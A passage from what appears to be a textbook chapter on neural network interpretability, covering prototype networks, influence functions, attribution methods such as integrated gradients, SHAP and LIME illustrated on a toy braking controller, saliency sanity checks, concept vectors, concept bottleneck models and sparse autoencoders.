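Whole-image prototypes do not suit photographs as well, partly because the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead. Their network, ProtoPNet, learned to identify 200 bird species with ten prototypes for each. It divides its internal representation of a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and compares every patch with every prototype:

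similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the patch and the prototype in the hidden layer, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. The score is high when d is small and approaches 0 as d grows. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the score of the best-matching patch. It then multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 for a prototypical wing. The user sees the matching regions of the photograph next to the training photographs that the prototypes come from.

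ProtoPNet's training loss has three terms:

total loss = classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst, the cluster cost, is the average squared distance between a training image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. Sep, the separation cost, is the negative of the same average, calculated with the nearest prototype of any other species. Lowering both costs pulls patches towards their own species' prototypes and pushes them away from those of other species.

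The next step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Otherwise, the picture shown would only approximate what the network uses. A last round of training adjusts the final weights and pushes those linking each prototype to other species towards zero. This makes the network rely less on arguments such as "it must be a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

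Adding prototypes to the networks lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and made two of the six versions more accurate. Chen and colleagues stress that the comparisons ProtoPNet shows are the ones it computes, unlike explanations fitted to a network afterwards.

### Similar to the network but not to the eye

The user still has to know how the network measures similarity. Without that, even the three-case controller can mislead. Suppose someone presses the emergency button while maintenance mode is on and neither sensor sees an obstacle, so the input is (0,0,1,1). This differs from the stored button case, (0,0,1,0), in one position and from (0,0,0,0) in two, so a person comparing the inputs would expect the vehicle to brake. But both hidden values are 0, so the network's nearest stored case is (0,0,0,0) and the vehicle does not brake.

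Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet has the same gap. They trained three versions on the bird photographs and selected test images in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head of the bird. Then they searched for pixel changes of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 that would move the match away from the head. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, and the networks still named the right species. But in one case the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the head had received.

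Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment, unlike the first, reproduces a problem that can arise without deliberate tampering, when training pictures come from different sources. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The networks found strong, sensible matches in compressed test photographs of those species, but similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped on the uncompressed originals, which look nearly identical. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation showed only a part of one bird next to a part of another. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more serious in medical imaging, where people are less able to spot an implausible match.

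They urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful. In their tests, training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. PIP-Net, a 2023 design, builds a similar idea into the training objective by rewarding the network for assigning the same prototype to matching patches in two altered copies of an image. This should bring its measure of similarity closer to human judgment, but only for the kinds of alteration the designers included.

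Another remedy is to say what the similarity consists of. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much each prototype depends on properties such as colour, shape and texture. A user can then see whether two wings were matched by colour or by outline. This helps by putting part of the explanation into words and scores, which implies that the example alone was not enough.

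*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) still treats ProtoPNet and its successors as the state of the art for prototype networks, but proves that the few prototypes shown may not be enough to guarantee the network's decision.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Attribution scores, the meanings of hidden units and extracted rules all describe the trained network. An engineer who wants to know which training records caused a fault needs a method that traces it back to the data, as influence functions were designed to do.

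Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a fault they had deliberately introduced into the training data. They had records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and a simple model that predicted whether each patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model trained on the altered data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The fault was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated each training patient's influence on one wrong prediction, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

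In another test, they mislabeled 10% of the emails in a spam filter's training set. Checking the most influential emails first uncovered the errors faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that the model fitted worst. Both tests used simple models whose loss is bowl-shaped, so they show what the method can do under good conditions. Finding the same faults with a deep network would be harder.

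Networks that use stored examples can expose a fault more directly. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, describes Memory Wrap, an addition to an image network that lets it use a set of training samples when making a prediction. In one case, the samples used by a poorly performing network showed that it was relying on the background of the pictures. A heat map might have revealed the same bias in a single picture, but it would not have identified the training pictures involved.

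Faults often come from a whole group of records, such as all those from one hospital. Removing a group moves the weights further than removing one record, so the standard formula becomes less accurate. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for this and gets estimates closer to the results of retraining, but shows the improvement only for linear models.

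Language models make the search much larger. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied influence functions to text classifiers, where the common alternative was a heat map over the input words. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a cheaper approximation of the Hessian to estimate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output in the larger models, but often shared only words with it in the smaller ones. Nobody can check these estimates by retraining a model that large without each passage in turn.

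OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's own language models for long passages that match a model's answer word for word, and within seconds returns the documents containing them. A match can show that a false statement was in the training data. It does not establish that the model would have answered differently without that document, since the same claim may appear in thousands of others in different words.

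## Attribution of a decision to input features

Attribution methods take a trained model, one input and the output to explain, and assign a number to each input feature. With most methods, a positive number means the feature raised the output and a negative number means it lowered the output.

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they compare the input with. Plain gradients compare it with inputs a tiny step away. Integrated gradients and Shapley values compare it with a reference input, and LIME compares it with a sample of altered copies.

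### Gradients

The simplest score is the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

gradientᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Here F is the network's output, x is the input and xᵢ is one feature of x. Training software already computes such slopes for the weights, so finding them for the pixels takes little extra computation.

At (1,1,0,0), the controller's gradient is (2,2,0,0). The hidden unit h1 is on, so a small increase in either sensor's value raises the score by twice that amount. The button and maintenance mode have gradients of 0 because the input to h2's ReLU is exactly 0, where most software sets the slope to 0. But pressing the button would raise the score from 1 to 3.

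Gradients also vanish when a network saturates, meaning that its output no longer responds to a feature that has already had its effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

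### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the bracket in front is the distance the feature has moved from its reference value. In the saturated example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

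The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, and a user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′).

The reference should represent the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for photographs and a list of zeros for word representations. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference always scores 0, so with a black reference every black pixel scores 0, even in an image of a dark object.

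Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished the network's errors from the attribution method's. One axiom is that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs should receive identical scores. Another is that if the input and reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should receive a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this second axiom. Among methods that follow a single path from reference to input, only integrated gradients satisfies these axioms and always treats interchangeable features alike.

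Attribution has also exposed faults. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to model outputs under the name SHAP. The idea is to reveal the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when each one arrives, and average over every possible order:

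φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The value v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known.

A network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so an explanation method has to supply the missing values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. In practice, software often takes the missing values from a background sample of data, as if the features were independent. The background sample serves the same purpose as the reference in integrated gradients.

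Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up. They show that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the full output, missing features score 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

Exact calculation becomes impossible as the number of features grows, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The controller has 16 subsets, while a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the results.

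Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x1, x2), a reference of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x1 is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have increased. They say that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

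### LIME

To build LIME's simple model of the behaviour near one input, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of a picture. The program makes copies with some of the parts removed, runs the original model f on each copy, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

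Here z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s showing which parts of the original it keeps. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalises complexity, usually by ruling out any g that uses more than a fixed number of parts. The result is a short list of words or patches, each with a weight.

LIME works without access to a model's internals, but it has to run the model many times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no list of image patches can explain that, because the tone covers the whole picture.

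In the best-known example from the LIME paper, a text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which was not apparent from its accuracy. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Both sensors or either one

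Integrated gradients can explain the controller's decision to brake on (1,1,0,0), with the all-zero input as the reference. The score rises from −1 at the reference to 1 at (1,1,0,0). Along the straight line between them, h1 is off for the first half and on for the second, so the slope of the score with respect to the camera input is 0 and then 2, which averages 1. The same holds for the radar, so the attribution is (1,1,0,0).

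For Shapley values, only the order of the camera and the radar matters. Whichever comes first adds nothing, and whichever comes second adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor 1, so the scores are again (1,1,0,0).

A second controller replaces h1 with x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which equals 1 when either sensor detects an obstacle, so this controller brakes on one detection. Along the line, the camera's slope is now 2 and then 0, which still averages 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever sensor is added first now contributes 2 and the other contributes 0, so each sensor's average is also 1. Both methods therefore give (1,1,0,0) for both controllers.

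The other methods do give different numbers for the two controllers. Each entry in the table lists the scores for the camera, the radar, the button and maintenance mode.

| Method | Both sensors needed | Either sensor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values, all-zero reference | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
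| Shapley values, all sixteen inputs as background | 0.75, 0.75, −0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 |
| LIME, favouring nearby copies | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The LIME row is calculated assuming four copies, weighted 1 for the original, 1/3 for each copy with one detection removed, and 1/9 for the copy with both removed.

An engineer could estimate what would happen if the radar missed the obstacle by subtracting the radar's score from the current score of 1. With the plain gradient, this correctly gives −1 for the first controller and 1 for the second. With integrated gradients or Shapley values from the all-zero reference, it gives 0 for both controllers, which is wrong in each case. If both sensors miss the obstacle, however, the plain gradient wrongly implies that the second controller would still brake, while the other two methods correctly give −1.

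A method that divides up the change from a reference is reliable for a full return to that reference but not for intermediate changes. These scores therefore settle only 2 of the controller's 16 inputs.

Changing the reference also changes what the scores mean. With the all-zero reference, the button scores 0 because it is unpressed in both the input and the reference. Against a background of all sixteen inputs, it scores −0.75 because not pressing it now counts against braking. This background gives the two controllers different scores, but other pairs of controllers would still share the same scores, because the calculation reduces sixteen outputs to four numbers.

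### Randomisation checks

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this with Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and several small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. Second, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

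Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. Grad-CAM draws a coarse map by weighting the patterns in the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative ones at every ReLU, which makes the pictures cleaner. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network.

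Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception had random weights, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as randomization began. The method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's value, so the picture shows through even when the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot judge a map by looking at it.

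*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier version of the work, criticized integrated gradients more strongly. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced its result to the way it compared maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. They match the black reference and score 0 for any network, which pushes the correlation between two maps towards 1. Excluding those pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what two sets of random slopes give after multiplication by the same image. Also keeping the signs of the scores lowered it to 0. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and they agreed that careless visualization can hide what the scores contain.

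Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in these checks. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map and a map from an untrained network may both highlight it. They instead combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into one picture whose label depended on only one of them. Maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps from untrained networks highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation showed this difference as well as plain gradients did.

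In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise scores close to the best possible on the usual measure, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. They also covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy to test whether the output changed most where the map was strongest. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, the reverse of their order in the randomisation checks.

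These replies weaken the case for using the checks to rank methods. A method can fail a check because of the task, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also argues, or pass because its maps are noisy. The warning about judging maps by eye still holds, and none of the critics disputes it.

### Methods that disagree

Two methods applied to the same prediction often give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into this in their daily work. The study compared six methods, and the median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

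That 2026 paper argues that much of the disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. The rows for the controller support this, since each number is correct for the quantity its method computes. Disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the reference and the way of filling in missing features, and the paper recommends checking this before drawing conclusions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but someone who asks for the main reason behind a decision still has to choose between the methods' answers.

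*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a combination of models that predicts credit risk. The two methods' top-ten lists shared eight features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could be due to chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank could use these methods to list factors worth examining, but not to tell an applicant which one mattered most.

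Even with a single method, the scores depend on which of several equally good models the developers happened to train. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is four lines long at its core, and a computer has checked it in the Lean language.

Suppose the controller's camera and radar always agreed in the training data. One training run might produce a network that relies on the camera, and another might produce an equally accurate network that relies on the radar. A faithful ranking would put the camera first for one network and the radar first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same across training runs has to misdescribe one of the networks or leave the two sensors tied.

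### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The limit holds even for a single network whose scores are computed exactly. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

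Suppose a vehicle's braking score depends on one feature, its speed, and is 0 at a standstill and 1 at 50 km/h. With the standstill as the reference, completeness requires the attribution to speed at 50 km/h to be 1. This attribution depends only on the scores at those two speeds, so it doesn't show whether a slightly higher speed would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

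Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a test between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, both for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

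specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the model could be any piecewise linear function, so it applies to ReLU networks of reasonable size. It does not cover linear models, which these methods describe correctly. It also does not cover the controller's yes/no inputs, although the "both" and "either" controllers still receive the same attributions.

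Attribution methods may work better on trained networks than on the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they checked whether the scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, as expected for questions about small changes, but every method was near chance on images.

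These questions are common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The same inference would be wrong for the controller's button, which scores 0 from the all-zero reference although pressing it would make the vehicle brake in many situations. Researchers using formal logic have also proved that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

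Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend settling on the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, they ask whether a 5% change in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, changes the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The controller needs only sixteen runs.

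When a model is audited for discrimination, its owner may want the scores to look innocent. Researchers have built models that discriminate but receive harmless-looking explanations from SHAP and LIME. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations added after training cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria.

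### Localisation tests on chest X-rays

Radiologists can mark where a disease shows on an X-ray, and researchers can compare saliency maps with those marks. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods this way. All seven, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026).

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) suggests that saliency maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. It counts a hit when the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map falls inside the area that experts outlined. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network. Radiologists who marked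 the most representative point scored 88.8%.

The rates also varied between hospitals. The next table covers all findings with expert outlines, including those without a radiologist's score for comparison.

| Source of the X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, USA | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, USA | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

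The type of finding mattered even more. DenseNet-121 scored 96.4% on the NIH images for an enlarged heart, which fills a large and predictable part of the picture.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) had earlier reported a more favorable result for Grad-CAM in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, which used eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one of their measures, Grad-CAM maps matched where a radiologist looked about as well as the radiologists matched one another. Because they did not separate the maps by diagnosis, the result shows that Grad-CAM highlights parts of the chest worth looking at but does not show that it explains a particular finding.

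A map that misses the disease may still be right about the network. If the network relied on a hospital's watermark or a chest tube, a faithful map should point there. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to localisation tests in 2017, using a butterfly photograph in which the leaf under the butterfly also contributed to the label.

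## What hidden units and directions inside a network stand for

An attribution score for the radar does not show how the network used the radar's signal to reach its decision. Explanations in the next class up give a meaning to a unit, a layer or a direction inside the network. Zhang and colleagues classify these explanations as global because a unit's meaning should hold for every input. They compare the idea to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

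### Drawing the input that excites a unit most

The most direct method, activation maximisation, searches for the input on which a unit is most active:

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λΩ(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on the input x, Ω(x) is a penalty on unnatural inputs, and λ is the weight of that penalty. For an image network, the program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. Researchers call the resulting picture a feature visualisation.

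Without a penalty, the picture is usually unrecognisable fine noise. Early penalties discouraged large pixel values. A later penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth pictures. Other methods restrict the search to pictures from an image generator trained on real photographs. All of these methods make the picture easier to recognise, but some of what the viewer recognises comes from the penalty or the generator.

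In the controller, h1 reaches its maximum of 1 on the four inputs where both sensors see an obstacle. With a penalty of λ for each value that is on, (1,1,0,0) scores highest, at 1 − 2λ, as long as λ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the all-off input scores highest, which is like a blank picture. Without a penalty, (1,1,0,0) also maximises the matching unit in the controller that brakes when either sensor sees an obstacle, so the same picture could describe both controllers.

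Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that this problem is general. Suppose a reader knows which inputs make a unit most and least active, and the unit's values on those inputs. If the reader guesses the midpoint of the two values for every other input, the error is never more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule based on the same information can guarantee a smaller error.

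They also deliberately built networks that produce misleading pictures. One design adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during the search. On photographs, each unit in the last layer works as before, but during the search a different unit takes over, so the picture can show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second design, all 512 units in one layer of another network produced nearly identical pictures, and the accuracy did not change.

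Visualisations can be a poor guide to a network even when nobody has tampered with it. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary image network processed photographs of a class and the visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat visualisation differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for a photograph of an unrelated object did. They still consider visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. People also often struggle to make sense of the visualisations.

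### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

A visualisation leaves the naming to the viewer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, legs, wood and the colour red. For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and mark the regions above that level. The score compares the unit's regions M with the concept's regions L:

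overlap = area in both M and L / area in M or L or both

Both areas are totals over the whole collection. A score of 1 means the unit and the concept mark exactly the same pixels. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit and a concept that mark the same number of pixels need to share only about 8% of them.

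To check the labels, raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and said whether a phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. A unit that responds to something outside the collection gets a poor score or a wrong name.

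The same score can be computed for the controller by counting inputs instead of pixels. The unit h1 is on for exactly the four inputs in which both sensors see an obstacle, so its score for that concept is 4/4 = 1. The camera sees an obstacle in eight inputs, including those four, so h1's score for "the camera sees an obstacle" is 4/8 = 0.5, more than twelve times the threshold. If the list of concepts contained only the four input variables, h1 would be labelled a camera detector or, with the same score, a radar detector.

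Even a perfect label for a hidden unit explains little unless the reader also knows how the unit affects the output. In the earlier count, the meanings of h1 and h2 let the reader predict the decision for three inputs, or for all sixteen with the output weights and bias, but only because the reader also knew that nothing else affects the decision. With the labels alone, the reader can't predict the decision for any input other than (1,1,0,0), because either unit might count for braking, against it or not at all.

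The labels also have to be exact. Suppose h1 is labelled "the camera sees an obstacle" and h2 is labelled "someone has pressed the button", each with a score of 0.5. A reader who combined these labels with the correct output weights would expect the vehicle to brake on twelve of the sixteen inputs. It brakes on only seven of those twelve, so the reader is wrong on five inputs. Hidden semantics can therefore rank below a simple local rule or equal to the complete one, depending on how much of the network's wiring the explanation includes.

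Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special by rotating a layer of AlexNet. They replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Similarly, the controller could add its hidden values into one unit, u = h1 + h2, and brake when 2u − 1 is above 0. It would make the same decisions, but u would score only 4/7 for "both sensors see an obstacle". A network's behaviour therefore does not determine whether its units have readable meanings.

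### Concepts as directions

A concept need not have its own unit. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which it usually took several filters together to encode one concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to look for a concept in a whole layer.

The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and some random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their hidden values in one layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector v. As few as 30 pictures from a search engine may be enough. The next step measures how the score for a class, such as zebra, changes when the hidden values move slightly in that direction:

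S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of hidden values for the picture x, and h turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In widely used image networks, stripes mattered for identifying zebras, and red for identifying fire engines. When pictures of stripes were sorted by their closeness to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, which suggests that a direction can pick up associations the user did not intend.

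A TCAV score can also mislead about what would happen to a real input. If the layer is h1 and h2 and the concept is "maintenance mode is on", the concept vector points towards lower values of h2, because maintenance mode holds h2 at 0. Moving along this vector lowers the braking score on all seven inputs where the vehicle brakes, so the TCAV score is 0 and maintenance mode appears to count against braking every time. But actually turning maintenance mode on would lower the score for only four of the seven. On (1,1,0,0), for example, h2 is already 0, so the vector points to a negative value that no input can produce.

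Zhang and colleagues classify TCAV as attribution, since it scores how much a concept such as stripes mattered to a prediction of "zebra", much as a saliency map scores pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes it as attributing a prediction directly to a concept. Kim and colleagues, however, put "beyond feature attribution" in the title of their TCAV paper. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that point to a place in the image from those that break a prediction down into concepts, and a score for stripes fits the second description better. TCAV can be classified either way because it first gives a hidden direction a meaning, which is hidden semantics, and then scores that direction's effect on the prediction, which is attribution.

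### Networks built around named concepts

Someone who knows in advance which concepts matter can build them into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give one layer exactly one unit per concept and train each unit to match labels supplied by people. The rest of the network sees only those units. One version trains both parts together by minimising

total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

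For knee X-rays, the network predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. For birds, it predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and uses them to name one of 200 species. The next table compares the networks' errors, measured as the typical error in the predicted grade for knees and the share of incorrect species predictions for birds.

| Training | Knee X-rays | Birds |
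|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts and prediction together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts first, then prediction | 0.418 | 24.3% |

Adding the concept layer didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did somewhat on the birds. It also made the concepts much easier to read off. The jointly trained bird network got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear classifiers used to find the same attributes in an ordinary network.

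The design also lets a person correct the network's reasoning. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur value and get a new grade. In the controller, an engineer who knows that a detection was a false echo can set h1 to 0, which gives s = −1, so the vehicle does not brake. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept mistakes raised accuracy substantially.

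This works only if each concept unit carries information about its concept alone. A unit for "bone spur" outputs a graded value, and training the whole network together can add extra information about the final answer to that value. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the part of the network that makes the prediction then relies on this leaked information, which makes the concepts less meaningful and correcting them less effective. The method also needs someone to label the concepts in every training image, although newer variants don't require this.

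### Separating mixed meanings

Few of these methods transfer directly to language models, where a single unit may respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a direction across many units, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has to represent pedestrians, cyclists and animals. It could store a pedestrian as (1, 0), a cyclist as (0, 1) and an animal as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is then active for pedestrians and animals, and the second for cyclists and animals, so neither has a single meaning. The values (0.6, 0.8) could also mean a faint pedestrian and a somewhat clearer cyclist, but this causes little confusion as long as the three seldom appear together.

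A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network trained on the hidden values of the first. Its encoder turns a list of hidden values x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them 0. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds the directions up, weighted by their strengths, to get a reconstruction x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective:

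loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

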